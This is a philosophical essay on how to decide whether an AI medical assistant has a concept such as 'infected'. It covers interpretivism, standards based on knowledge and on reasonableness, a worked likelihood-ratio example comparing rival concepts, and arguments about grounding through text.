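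Williams starts from the role that the concept, *W*, plays in blame. Someone who judges that an act was *W* blames the person who did it, unless she thinks he had an excuse, and she doesn't blame him if she judges that it was not *W*. Williams also assumes, for the sake of the example, that the Kantopians are right about what wrongness is.

Sally thinks that Harry's cheating in an exam was *W*, and she blames him for it. She thinks that his tactical voting was not *W*, and she doesn't blame him for that. To find out what *W* refers to, Williams relies on four claims about a reasonable person:

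1. Judging that an unexcused act was wrong directly makes her blame whoever did it.
2. Judging that the act had some other feature doesn't directly make her blame him, unless that feature guarantees that the act was wrong.
3. Judging that an act was not wrong directly stops her from blaming him.
4. Judging that the act lacked some other feature doesn't directly stop her, unless every wrong act has that feature.

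Suppose *W* meant "fails to produce the most pleasure". On Williams's assumptions about wrongness, an act can have that feature without being wrong, so by the second claim it would be unreasonable for Sally to blame Harry just because *W* applies to his voting. Suppose instead that *W* meant "deceives for selfish ends". Any act with that feature is wrong, but Harry's voting could be wrong in some other way, so by the fourth claim it would be unreasonable for Sally not to blame him just because *W* doesn't apply. Her blaming and her not blaming are both reasonable only if *W* means "is wrong".

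This holds even if Sally is a convinced utilitarian. She notices that Harry's cheating reduced total pleasure, infers from her moral theory that it was wrong, and then blames him. Her theory is mistaken, but she reached it by thinking hard about cases and arguing with people she trusts, so her belief in it is reasonable. If we took *W* to mean what her theory says, more of her beliefs would be true, but the step from *W* to blame would no longer make sense.

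The derivation assumes that nothing else about Sally outweighs the link to blame. Williams concedes that this can fail. Someone might go from "this didn't produce the most pleasure" to "this was *W*" as a brute habit, with no theory behind it. No interpretation would then make both that habit and her blaming reasonable, so he concludes that her *W* doesn't determinately refer to wrongness. But he allows that Sarpek, an imaginary Klingon who blames people for acts of mercy, may well have thoughts about wrongness, depending on which moral theory is right. Nearly all of those thoughts would be false.

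*W* would not play this role in a machine that never blames anyone. But other philosophers tie "wrong" to decisions about what to do, and Williams thinks his argument also works with that role. One might check whether an AI system's judgment that a request is wrong directly affects its willingness to help.

### Grounds for applying a concept

Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) ties concepts to reasons more locally, by giving each concept a *possession condition*, which states what a thinker must do to have it. To have the concept "and", she must find it compelling, without further argument, to infer "the skin is red and hot" from "the skin is red" and "the skin is hot", and to infer each of those from "the skin is red and hot". The concept refers to whatever makes these inferences preserve truth. For an observational concept such as "red", the condition mentions the experiences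 on the basis of which she is willing to apply it.

A condition like this is much harder to write for "infected". The six-year-old who knows only that infected cuts get worse has the concept without drawing most of a surgeon's inferences. Williams says he has no such condition for "cat", "game" or "carburettor" either. He expects much of human thinking to be too messy for each concept to have its own short list of inferences, which is one reason he prefers to ask how reasonable the whole person is.

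In *Fixing Reference* (2015), Imogen Dickie makes a similar connection for thoughts about particular things. Roughly, a set of beliefs is about whichever object their source of justification is suited to getting right, so that a justified belief about it is false only through bad luck. When someone watches a ball roll across a table, the beliefs she forms are about that ball because watching it is a good way to find out about it.

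### The standard stated

These ideas can be combined in a form that applies to a machine:

*A system has the concept C if treating one of its terms or states as meaning C makes its responses to evidence reasonable, and no rival concept does so better.*

"Responses" include the first answer, but also withdrawing a judgement, becoming less confident, asking for a missing fact and recommending something different. "Reasonable" means that the system responds because of the evidence. A case from Siantonas shows why this is necessary. Hardy, who has no interest in mathematics, mutters "There are that many of them". He understands basic arithmetic, which implies that there are 21 prime numbers between 100 and 200, so in a sense he has excellent grounds for believing this. But he has never worked it out, so those grounds are no reason to think that his mutter was about primes.

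The final clause, about rivals, usually matters most. The assistant's reply to the user with the cut shin was reasonable whether its "infected" means infected or "looks inflamed", so that exchange alone can't show which concept it has. A better test is how the assistant responds to evidence that bears differently on the two concepts, such as a reliable culture that comes back clean while the skin is still red. Likelihood ratios can measure how much such evidence bears on each concept. If two concepts make equally good sense of everything the system would do, on Lewis's view there is no fact about which it has.

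Using these ideas as a test for AI systems is a reconstruction. The general project is Davidson's, and Lewis supplied charity about what one ought to believe. The idea of substantive rationality as responsiveness to reasons comes from Williams. He mentions "future general AI", along with octopuses and aliens, as possible thinkers that may not think in anything like sentences, but his theory is about what makes an interpretation correct and doesn't provide a procedure for testing chatbots. He also interprets an agent's beliefs and desires all at once, so considering one concept while holding the others fixed is a simplification. Siantonas defends it as the usual way to see what a particular principle implies.

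### When the evidence misleads

The assistant's mistake about the cream reaction is not evidence that it lacks the concept. Its reply was reasonable given what the user wrote, and how well it responded to her message does not depend on whether the reply was true.

The same point rules out reading "infected" as "infected or reacting to a cream". That reading makes the reply true, but this isn't enough to justify it. It also makes the assistant's later behaviour harder to understand. Suppose the user mentions the cream and a clean culture, and the assistant says that the wound probably isn't infected after all. If "infected" had covered reactions to creams, the assistant would have had no reason to retract its earlier reply. The same reasoning supports the earlier proposal to work out what the man who saw a cow at night was thinking from what he expected next.

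Dickie presses Williams on how far this can go. In Dickie's example, someone sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so, but in fact a demon is hitting balls with a tennis racquet on a whim. Colour explains nothing in that world, so Dickie asks why we should take the observer to be thinking about redness rather than some contrived property that explains equally little. Williams answers that the observer's belief is still justified because it is the best explanation of what she has seen, and an explanation can be good without being accurate.

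Williams supports this answer with Alvin Plantinga's account of justification, on which a justified belief comes from a properly functioning system that aims at truth and is reliable in normal circumstances. Williams then has to say that the demon's world isn't normal, even for people who have always lived there. So the account of reasonableness also relies on normal conditions, which caused trouble for the tracking standard. Their role is smaller here, because they help to settle which ways of forming beliefs are good and don't directly settle what each state is about. But anyone who already thought the notion of normal conditions was hopeless should still be worried.

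Misleading evidence excuses a mistake only if the system used the evidence it had. If the user had written that this cream always gives her a weeping rash, the assistant would have had a *defeater*, information that weakens the support her symptoms would otherwise give its conclusion. Ignoring it would count against the assistant.

### Objections

The standard looks circular. To judge whether a response was reasonable, we need to know what the system's evidence was, and that seems to require knowing what its states already mean. Williams accepts that something has to come first, so he takes the content of perceptions and actions as given. He explains perceptual content by function, so that a perceptual state is about whatever is supposed to cause it. His theory therefore depends on a theory of the tracking kind. The remaining contents have to be worked out together, much as the answers in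 a crossword support one another. Siantonas points out that it is easier to settle what a neighbour means by "dog" if we also consider what she means by "breed" and "species". This is a good answer for creatures that perceive things, but it leaves open what the starting point would be for an assistant that receives only text.

People are also often unreasonable, and they still have concepts. Lewis allowed for this, since he thought that ordinary psychology credits people with "a modicum of rationality", and that perfect Bayesians would need far more memory and calculating power than anyone has. It also helps to compare rival interpretations of what someone means. In a case from Siantonas, a normally honest host lies to a guest, telling her that trick lighting makes one bean bag look red and that another, which looks blue, is really the red one. The guest ignores him, and the next day she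 says of one of the bags that it was red. She was unreasonable to ignore him whichever bag she means, so this doesn't help us choose between them. But if she means the bag that looked red, she was at least reasonable to go by her eyesight.

An assistant can likewise ignore some defeaters and still mean infection, if that reading makes the best sense of its other responses. It is unclear how many lapses are too many. Elliott notes that Lewis never tried to say exactly what counts as close enough, and thought it pointless to seek precision where there isn't any. This imprecision may be acceptable for humans, since nobody seriously doubts that they have concepts, but it is harder to accept when the question is whether a machine has any.

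Lewis had another reply that is hard to apply to machines. He held that a person can have a belief because he is in a state that usually plays a certain role in others of his kind, even if it doesn't play that role in him. Karl might believe he is a fool even though the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief. It is not obvious what the assistant's kind would be. Copies with the same weights all have the same lapses, and other companies' models may work quite differently inside.

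A further worry is that "the best interpretation" makes concepts depend on the interpreter. On Elliott's reading, this worry applies more to Davidson than to Lewis, because for Davidson having a belief just is being interpretable in that way. Lewis used the interpreter as a device for setting out how mental states normally relate to evidence, behaviour and each other. He compared assigning contents to assigning numbers to temperatures. We can choose Celsius or Fahrenheit, but our choice doesn't affect whether the kettle is hotter than the bath. Similarly, a nurse doesn't give the assistant the concept of infection by believing that it understands infection.

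The standard may still depend partly on us. Lewis's version of charity compares Karl's way of learning with ours, and Karl is human. A machine might generalise in ways no human would and count as unreasonable for that reason alone. Williams avoids this by appealing to what there is reason to believe, regardless of who is judging, but people who disagree about reasons will still reach different verdicts about the machine.

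Finally, the standard might be too generous. For example, the chemical strip's change of colour could pass for a reasonable response to evidence of infection. But "this chemical is present" accounts for the strip at least as well as "infected" does, and it also explains why nothing else affects the colour. Rival interpretations like this one rule out most simple devices, but not a program that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Williams handles that case by requiring the right sort of internal states.

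### Knowledge instead of reasonableness

Timothy Williamson thinks reasonableness is too generous for a different reason. He imagines a brain that has been in a vat for decades, receiving artificial stimulation. It seems to see a tall woman in front of it and thinks "She's tall". By coincidence, a tall woman is standing in front of the vat. The thought seems reasonable, and it would be true of her, but the brain has no connection with her and can't be thinking about her.

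Williamson proposes that the correct interpretation of someone is the one that attributes the most knowledge to them. On this view, the brain's thought isn't about the woman, because the brain can't know anything about her. Siantonas replies on behalf of the reasonableness view that the brain may have some reason to believe there is a tall woman before it, but has no reason to believe anything about this particular woman, since she didn't cause the experience. That reply works only if what is reasonable depends partly on where a belief came from, and Siantonas thinks Williams still needs to give a full account of this.

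Maximising knowledge also has difficulties. In a case that Siantonas takes from Aidan McGlynn, a woman on a hallucinogen seems to see several people, but only one of them, Helen, is real. When the woman attends to Helen, she is clearly thinking about Helen. But on Williamson's view her beliefs aren't knowledge, because she could so easily have been mistaken.

The cream raises a similar problem. If "infected" means infected, the assistant has a false belief in every case of a cream reaction and knows nothing about infection. If it means "looks inflamed", the assistant knows something each time. A run of misleading messages would therefore favour the "looks inflamed" reading, even though a doctor who received the same messages would have made the same judgements. Williamson could answer that when the messages aren't misleading, the assistant has more informative knowledge if "infected" means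 infected. Which reading is favoured would then depend on the mix of cases and on how one counts knowledge.

As a compromise, Siantonas proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that gives it the best dispositions to know. Suppose his phone has frozen at 9:30 and the time is really 10:30. If we took him to believe that it is 10:30, he would be right only by luck. The correct interpretation is that he believes it is 9:30, because this credits him with trusting his phone, which gives him knowledge whenever the phone works.

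This depends on what is normal, by which Siantonas means what needs no special explanation, rather than what is most common. A family may normally gather at Christmas even if a pandemic, a snowstorm and an injury have prevented it in most recent years, because only the missed gatherings need a special explanation. By that test, stopped clocks and lies are abnormal, while winning a lottery is normal. The test is harder to apply to creams, because redness is an ordinary effect of irritated skin, but a red, weeping cut that isn't infected does seem to need explaining.

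For the medical assistant, Siantonas's theory explains what "reasonable" means in the evidence standard more than it competes with that standard. He says he is putting a knowledge-based account of rationality into Williams's framework. His account considers only beliefs, which suits a test of how a system responds to evidence. But it also means he can't simply adopt Williams's argument from blame when he turns to moral concepts.

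### Fixing basic concepts first

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers objects that Williams uses a more complex theory than he needs. Williams already assumes that perceptions have content, and Chalmers thinks this can settle Lucy's case without substantive rationality. Suppose she can perceive things up to 100 metres away, and her concept of distance gets its content from perception. She can then think about something 200 metres away by combining shorter distances, and about York by combining many more. So basic concepts of space and colour should come first, and other concepts should get their content from inferences that connect them to the basic ones and to each other.

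Chalmers also doubts that being reasonable about evidence or morality has much to do with having thoughts. We can easily imagine someone completely amoral and, with slightly more difficulty, someone who never learns from experience. It is much harder to imagine someone who accepts "if it's infected, it needs treating" and "it's infected", but regularly refuses to conclude that it needs treating. He infers that logic and choosing means to one's ends matter far more to content than induction does. He adds that "reasonable" is a normative term, so a theory that explains content in terms of reasonableness must also explain reasonableness before it fits into a scientific picture of the world.

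Williams doubts that perception can do this much. His account of perceptual function gives content to whole perceptual states, but Chalmers needs one that gives content to their separate parts, such as the part that stands for distance. The permutation argument applies again here. If a part has the function of responding to things one metre apart, it can equally have the function of responding to things that stand in a suitably twisted relation, because the same events would involve both. Chalmers could look for a finer account of function, but neither claims to have settled whether one exists.

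Chalmers thinks a concept like "cat" gets its content largely from what a thinker would count as a cat and what she would infer from something's being one. On this view, an examiner would test the assistant's grasp of "infected" differently. She could describe cases in full, such as a wound with healthy-looking skin in which microbes are multiplying and destroying tissue, and ask whether each is infected. An assistant that had learned a textbook definition could get all of these right and still go on calling a wound infected after a culture came back negative. Chalmers could say that it has the concept but reasons badly with it. On the evidence standard, whether it has the concept would depend on whether "infected" makes better sense of its responses, including that mistake, than "looks inflamed" does.

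## A worked example: which concept does the evidence show?

An examiner applies the evidence standard to the medical assistant by working out how a reasonable thinker who used "infected" to mean infected would respond to each finding, and how one who used the word to mean something else would respond. She then compares both with what the assistant does. Simple arithmetic makes the comparison more precise. The numbers for the shin wound are invented for illustration and are not suitable for diagnosis.

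### Updating on a wound

Suppose one in five cuts like the user's is infected. The *prior* probability of infection, before she has described the skin, is then 0.20. The *odds* of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the odds of infection at this point are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

A *likelihood ratio* measures the force of a finding. It is the probability of the finding if the wound is infected, divided by its probability if the wound isn't. If redness spreads around 90% of infected cuts and 30% of uninfected ones, its ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 favours infection, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 makes no difference. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the rule for revising the odds:

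$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Redness raises the odds of infection from 0.25 to 0.75, the posterior odds (the odds after the finding). Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability of infection, which is now 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. If the user then reports pus, which has a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to about 0.82.

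Multiplying twice is valid only if 6 is the ratio for pus among wounds that are already red. If pus and redness tend to occur together even in uninfected wounds, the pus adds less evidence. If its ratio were 2, for example, the final probability would be 0.60.

Suppose the user has reported only the redness, and then mentions an allergy to the dressing that fully explains it. Her skin would be red whether or not the cut was infected, so the redness now has a ratio of 1. If the allergy doesn't itself make infection more or less likely, the odds go back to 0.25 and the probability to 0.20. The allergy cancels the support that the redness gave, but it doesn't show that the cut is uninfected, so the probability doesn't fall to zero. If she had also reported pus, the pus would still count as evidence, and the probability would be 0.60.

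The review *Does this patient have an infection of a chronic wound?* found likelihood ratios between 11 and 20 for increasing pain and between 0.64 and 0.88 for its absence. The absence of increasing pain therefore did little to rule infection out. Other signs seemed to be of limited use in chronic wounds, but they are more reliable in most acute wounds, such as a four-day-old cut.

### Three candidate concepts

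The examiner wants to know whether the assistant's "infected" means "infected", "looks inflamed" or "has been called infected". It is natural to suspect the third of a system that learned from text, and an assistant with that concept would apply it whenever somebody had said that the wound was infected. The table gives the reasonable change in confidence for each concept, starting each time from a user who has mentioned only a cut.

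| Finding | "Infected" | "Looks inflamed" | "Has been called infected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pus with spreading redness | Rises to 0.82 | Rises to near certainty | Barely changes |
| Redness that an allergy fully explains | Stays at 0.20 | Rises to near certainty | Barely changes |
| A neighbour calls the wound infected | Rises somewhat | Rises somewhat | Becomes certain |
| A scan shows deep infection under normal skin | Rises sharply | Falls to near zero | Barely changes |

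The assistant gets messages describing pus and redness every day, but its answers to them don't show whether it is using the concept "infected" or "looks inflamed". The allergy case does, because the skin is just as red but the redness no longer supports infection. The scan case separates the concepts in the opposite direction, by supporting infection without making the skin look more inflamed. The examiner needs both cases, since an assistant that became more cautious whenever a user added a detail would pass the allergy test by accident but fail the scan test.

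Doctors do see wounds whose appearance is misleading. *Lack of Reliability of Clinical/Visual Assessment of Chronic Wound Infection* cites work by Robson and Heggers in which surgeons about to close wounds couldn't reliably tell by eye which were infected.

The scan report also has to describe what the scan shows, such as a walled-off pocket of fluid deep in the muscle, and leave the conclusion to the assistant. If it contains the phrase "deep infection", somebody has called the wound infected, and the last column should be "becomes certain".

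The neighbour's opinion is hard to judge because a layperson's word is real evidence. In *Linking Patient-Reported and Clinician-Assessed Wound Status via Chatbot-Based Digital Surveillance*, Su, Lin and Huang (2026) studied 159 patients in Taipei who sent in photographs of their wounds and said whether they thought the wounds were infected. A surgeon independently decided which cases needed a callback. For acute wounds, patients reported infection in 52.6% of the submissions that led to a callback and 12.2% of those that didn't, a ratio of about 4.3. The ratio is rough, because only 19 acute submissions led to a callback and a callback is not quite the same as an infection. But it means the examiner can't fail the assistant merely for listening to the neighbour.

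She can ask a follow-up question instead. Patients with acute wounds were more likely to report infection when they also reported redness, so a neighbour's opinion may partly repeat what the user has already said. Suppose the user adds that the neighbour saw only the redness, and that the redness comes from her allergy. Confidence in "infected" should then return to about 0.20, but confidence in "has been called infected" should not change, because the neighbour did say it.

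The same arithmetic applies to the examiner's own conclusions. Suppose the assistant withdraws its diagnosis when told about the allergy. If she gives this a probability of 0.9 for a system whose word meant "infected" and 0.15 for one whose word meant "looks inflamed", the withdrawal favours "infected" by a ratio of 6 to 1. When the assistant diagnoses infection after a report of pus and redness, the ratio is close to 1 because both systems would be about equally likely to give that diagnosis, and it stays close to 1 however many times the assistant repeats it.

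These tests can rule out only the rival concepts the examiner has thought of. For example, "has bacteria growing in it" would fit every row of the table well. *Recommendations for microbiological sampling in infected hard-to-heal wounds* explains that bacteria inevitably colonise the surface of an ulcer, and that colonisation without signs of infection needs no antimicrobial treatment. To tell the two concepts apart, the examiner could describe an ulcer that is healing well, with no pain or swelling, but from which a swab has grown bacteria. If an assistant calls this ulcer infected, it may only mean that the ulcer has bacteria growing in it.

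### An accurate assistant and a reasonable one

Suppose a clinic tries two assistants on the same 100 patients, 50 of whom have infected wounds. The nurses nearly always write "pus" in the notes when a wound is infected. The *keyword assistant* labels a wound infected whenever the notes contain that word. It catches 47 of the infected wounds and raises two false alarms, so it is right in 95 cases.

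The *careful assistant* weighs everything in the notes, including a laboratory report on a tissue sample. The laboratory returned the wrong result for 20 of the infected wounds and 20 of the uninfected ones, and nothing in the notes reveals the errors. The careful assistant relies on the reports and is right in 60 cases.

By the tracking standard, the keyword assistant does much better than the careful assistant at this clinic. Its hit rate is 94% and its false-alarm rate is 4%, while the careful assistant's rates are 60% and 40%.

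The evidence standard reverses this ranking, and one of the careful assistant's mistakes shows why. Redness and pus have raised the probability of infection to 0.82 when a laboratory reports that the sample was clean. Such a report from a good laboratory might have a likelihood ratio of 0.05, which lowers the odds from 4.5 to 0.225 and the probability to about 0.18. The assistant says that the wound probably isn't infected. It is wrong, but its mistake resembles that of the observer in the demon's world, which Williams attributes to good reasoning from biased data.

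The keyword assistant's successes depend on how the nurses word their notes. It says "infected" when a nurse writes "no pus", and it misses a wound leaking thick yellow fluid. If the clinic's manager asked the nurses to write "discharge" instead of "pus", the assistant would never say "infected" again and its score would fall to 50. The concept that best fits this behaviour is "has the word 'pus' in the notes". If someone tells the careful assistant about the laboratory's errors, it disregards the report and goes back to 0.82. Its score would also improve if the laboratory fixed those errors, without any change to the assistant.

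A defender of tracking could reply that only normal conditions count, and that a laboratory with so many wrong results isn't normal. That would bring the two rankings closer. But she would also have to explain why nurses who always use the same word are abnormal, and the scores from this clinic don't provide a reason.

The careful assistant's excuse has limits. The recommendations on microbiological sampling say that laboratory findings from chronic wounds have no absolute value and that the diagnosis of infection is mainly clinical. An assistant that let a single surface swab overrule pus, fever and spreading redness would be trusting the swab too much. A reasonable assistant would also begin to doubt the laboratory if its reports repeatedly contradicted the other signs.

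Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, chose accuracy over reasonableness as a standard for counting an internal state as a belief. They thought reasonableness was much harder to test, since it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the high-quality internet. They also thought true beliefs explain a system's success better than merely reasonable ones.

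Their argument favours the keyword assistant less than it might seem to. They require accuracy only on questions where we would expect the system to be right, and nobody would expect an assistant with bad laboratory reports to be right. They also allow that reasonableness may be the more useful test for models trained on specially curated data. An examiner who writes the patients' notes has some of the same control over the evidence, although she can't control what the assistant learned in training.

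### Does a reasonable response have to be exact?

Requiring an assistant to use the formula for updating the odds would be a strict test, and many doctors would fail it. According to Habibzadeh, most practising physicians dislike working with probabilities and odds. Yet a general practitioner and a cardiologist will interpret the same blood test for heart damage differently, because they know from experience how common heart attacks are among their own patients. They respond to the prior probability without calculating anything.

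People who do calculate make mistakes too. In explaining the method, Habibzadeh puts the prior probability of prostate cancer in a 25-year-old man at 0.5% in one passage and 5% in another. After the same positive test, the man's probability of having cancer is less than 5% with the first figure and 34% with the second. Nobody would conclude from this inconsistency that Habibzadeh lacks the concept of cancer.

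Often there is no exact answer. If the prior probability is 0.20, increasing pain raises it to 0.73 with a likelihood ratio of 11 and to 0.83 with a ratio of 20. The review gives no reason to mark down an assistant that answers 0.75 or 0.80.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires exact updating. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Richard Pettigrew's view that there are good arguments for planning to update this way, but none showing that someone who fails to carry out the plan is irrational. They leave open whether language models' beliefs must meet any such requirement, and they don't expect perfect consistency from models or people.

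In another respect, exact updating is too weak a requirement. Suppose an assistant treats spreading redness as three times as common around clean cuts as around infected ones. When told about the redness, it applies the formula correctly and lowers the probability of infection from 0.20 to about 0.08, even though the ratio it started with is absurd.

A better test is whether the assistant's confidence changes in the right direction and order. Redness should raise its confidence, and pus should raise it further. An allergy should remove most of the increase from redness but leave most of the increase from pus. Both a perfect calculator with sensible ratios and a good nurse who knows nothing about odds would pass this test.

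### How much is enough?

An assistant can move in the right direction and still hardly move. One way to measure this is to compare *L*, the ratio by which its odds ought to change, with *M*, the ratio by which they do change:

$$r = \frac{\log M}{\log L}$$

A score of 1 means the response is exactly the right size, 0 means there is no response, and a negative score means the assistant's confidence moved the wrong way. If redness raises its confidence from 0.20 to 0.30 instead of 0.43, *r* is about 0.5.

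The examiner can interpret the score by comparing it with what rival concepts predict, though no score marks the point at which a system acquires a concept. When the allergy explains the redness, a system whose word means "infected" should go from 0.43 back to 0.20, which gives *r* a value of 1. A system whose word means "looks inflamed" should stay at 0.43, which gives *r* a value of 0. A fall to 0.25 is closer to what "infected" predicts. A fall to 0.30 is about halfway between the two predictions, so it is little help in choosing between the concepts.

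Strong evidence makes the choice easier. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a paper on tests for a plant disease, classes the change in probability as small for ratios from 2 to 5 and large for ratios above 10. Redness has a small effect by this standard, so an assistant could easily miss it because it handles numbers poorly. That explanation is less plausible if the assistant ignores a finding with a ratio of 20.

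The evidence a system responds to must be enough to rule out the rival concepts, but it needn't include a minimum number of kinds of evidence or any particular kind. A doctor who has lost her sight, for example, can't see redness but still has the concept of infection. A system that responds only to pus probably has the concept "has pus". Adding redness doesn't help much, because "has pus or is red" would explain its behaviour equally well. Fever, tissue samples and scans help more, because little connects them all except infection.

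Herrmann and Levinstein say that their conditions for belief come in degrees: the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of the state as a belief. Crediting concepts by degree seems right for how well an interpretation fits, but an average score can be misleading. One assistant might always handle pus and neighbours correctly and always fail on allergies and scans. Another might handle each kind of case correctly half the time, with no pattern to its mistakes. Both score 50%, but the first has a good grasp of "looks inflamed", while the second may have a poor grasp of "infected" or no stable concept at all.

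It would therefore be odd to say that the consistent assistant has half the concept of infection, because its word refers to something else. It makes more sense to speak of having the concept to a degree once "infected" is already the best interpretation of the word and the question is how often the assistant's use fits that interpretation. Williams allows for this, since he accepts that a thinker may fit the pattern of reasoning that goes with a concept only approximately, with exceptions, or only while certain other conditions hold.

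### When two candidates fit equally well

Two concepts may fit the evidence equally well because the examiner hasn't yet found a case that separates them. Medical records can make such cases hard to find. *Is my wound infected?*, a study of an imaging technique, counted a wound as infected when an experienced clinician considered it infected. *Development and validation of a prediction model for infection* required both recorded signs and treatment for a definite diagnosis. These labels are sensible for medical research, but a test that used them as its correct answers couldn't separate "infected" from "a doctor has judged it infected".

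Herrmann and Levinstein describe the same difficulty for a model's representation of truth. Researchers have to test it on claims whose truth is settled, and most Westerners may believe all the true ones, so the test may not distinguish "true" from "true and believed by most Westerners". For wounds, the examiner can write cases in which the doctors were wrong, such as one where two surgeons say that a wound is clean and a biopsy the next day finds infection.

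The biopsy can't distinguish "infected" from "a doctor with all the evidence would call it infected". It would change that doctor's mind too, so any finding that supports one concept supports the other. As with the locker keys, the concepts still differ in what they can explain, because what a doctor would say about the wound can't cause a fever. If the assistant explains the user's fever by saying that her wound is infected, it makes more sense to credit it with the concept of infection than with the concept of what a doctor would say.

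Sometimes nothing will settle which of the two concepts the system has. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave many such cases indeterminate, and that theorists increasingly combine use with information about what a state correlates with. Correlation can help only if the two candidate concepts sometimes apply to different wounds.

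If both interpretations still fit the evidence, the examiner should report that the assistant's "infected" is indeterminate between them. A nurse can then rely on whatever both imply. For instance, if the two interpretations are "infected" and "has bacteria growing in it", the assistant's reply gives her reason to think the wound contains bacteria, but she should examine the patient before giving antibiotics.

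## Can text alone supply the evidence?

The examiner gives the medical assistant every finding in words. A doctor can look at the shin and press on it, but the assistant only reads that the skin is red and hot. So perhaps all its evidence is about words, and its "infected" means at best something about how texts describe wounds. "Has been called infected" was a crude version of this rival interpretation, and the examiner could write a case to rule it out. The general version is harder to rule out because every case she writes is another text.

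The best-known form of the objection is a story published in 2020 by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Iwan Williams, 2025) retells it. (Robert Williams, who built on Lewis's ideas about interpretation, is a different philosopher.) Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. Its answers sound sensible, but it has never come across a coconut, so when the islander writes about coconuts, it has no way to connect the signal with one. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

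### Butlin's argument

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that the objection succeeds against some systems but not others. He assumes, as teleosemantic theories do, that what a state represents depends on its function. The parts of a system get their functions from the function of the whole. So if we know a system's function, we can work out what information it needs, and therefore what it probably represents.

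GPT-3, the language model that Butlin had in mind, had the job of continuing texts in likely ways, which requires information about which words occur together and in what order. It can represent the word "rash", but Butlin saw no reason to think it represents rashes. A diagnostic chatbot's job is to find out what is wrong with a user and recommend what to do. By far the most likely way for it to do this is to build a record of the user, for instance that she has a red patch on her calf and lives in the tropics. Its advice will tend to be better the more accurate the record is. So the chatbot represents skin and rashes, even though it learns about them only through text.

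Although GPT-3 could answer 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test, Butlin thought it was more likely to represent which sentences are common than facts about the world, since it could be expected to repeat common misconceptions. It didn't matter to him that people could use GPT-3 for diagnosis, because he held that only the purposes that shaped a system determine what its states are about. He would therefore reject the proposal that a company can change this by putting a chatbot to a new use.

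Butlin held that a chatbot has the concept "rash" only if it represents rashes and also recombines what it represents, to satisfy Evans's constraint. He thought a good chatbot would do this unprompted. If a user mentions a rash, for example, it might hypothesize that she has shingles and choose questions to test this.

Butlin used *social externalism* to explain how such a chatbot could share our concepts. This is the view that what a thinker's concept refers to depends partly on what her words mean in her community. On this view, the man who thinks he has arthritis in a muscle is still thinking about arthritis, because he shows *deference* to doctors: he means by the word whatever they mean by it, and will accept their correction. In Butlin's example, a chatbot calls a marker-pen stain a "tattoo", the user corrects it, and the chatbot changes how it uses the word.

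Fodor and Millikan suggest another way to borrow a concept. Someone who can't recognise a curlew's call can still track curlews if a friend speaks up whenever he hears one. A chatbot could track headaches in much the same way, through people who say they have one.

### What has changed since 2021

Butlin could treat language models and chatbots as different kinds of system. The medical assistant is both, because its makers took a text predictor and trained it further, partly on reviewers' rankings of its replies.

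Iwan Williams argues that further training can change a model's task from predicting text to answering questions correctly. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and most people still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to answer correctly. Pretraining rewards the likely word even if it makes the sentence false, whereas reviewers in further training can mark an answer down because it is false.

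By Butlin's principles, then, a text predictor with this training may represent wounds. But a reviewer who rates the reply about the shin has never seen it, so she can judge only whether "infected" was a sensible reply to the message. She therefore rewards reasonable responses to descriptions, and rewards true diagnoses only to the extent that reasonable ones tend to be true. This fits the evidence standard better than the tracking standard. It also introduces a new rival interpretation, "what a reviewer would approve of", which would need its own test cases.

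Many assistants can now search documents, keep notes outside the model and run code, and some accept photographs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole system over time. They argue that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for representing the world. A model that receives pixels may represent only patterns of pixels, and connecting a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't give the model's states new content. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's bodily state and actions. Some internal states in these systems persist because they help the robot act successfully.

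Under the evidence standard, a simpler use of photographs is to check what the user says. If she writes that the skin looks normal but her photograph shows spreading redness, the assistant has a reason to doubt her description that doesn't depend on anyone's words.

### From texts to wounds

Coelho Mollo and Millière think even a text-only model can meet their two conditions for representing something. The model must have an internal state that carries information about the thing, and training must have kept that state because the information helped. The information can be indirect. For example, people with infected wounds write different things from people with clean ones, so text carries traces of infection. For the second condition, they rely mainly on further training that rewards accurate answers. They suggest more tentatively that training on prediction alone may be enough in a domain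 with strict rules, such as a board game. They add that a system can represent things without having a mind or understanding language.

Text connects words to things only loosely. As Iwan Williams points out, people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer. A message to a medical assistant about a cut is a better sign of a cut, since most people who send one are injured in that way, but most of the model's training text was unlike such messages.

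Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, doubt that human feedback gives a model's words their meaning, because models trained without it also produce text that seems meaningful. They first try to explain that meaning without crediting models with any beliefs. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare although the copier has no thoughts about him. They argue that a language model's sentences, even ones nobody has written before, could borrow their meaning in a similar way, because the model's words come from human text. The output is also intelligible because the training text was, whereas training on gibberish would have produced gibberish.

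This explanation does not easily account for new names. When asked to pick a historical figure and describe him under an invented name, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, grew paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, GPT-4 can't have copied the reference from its training text.

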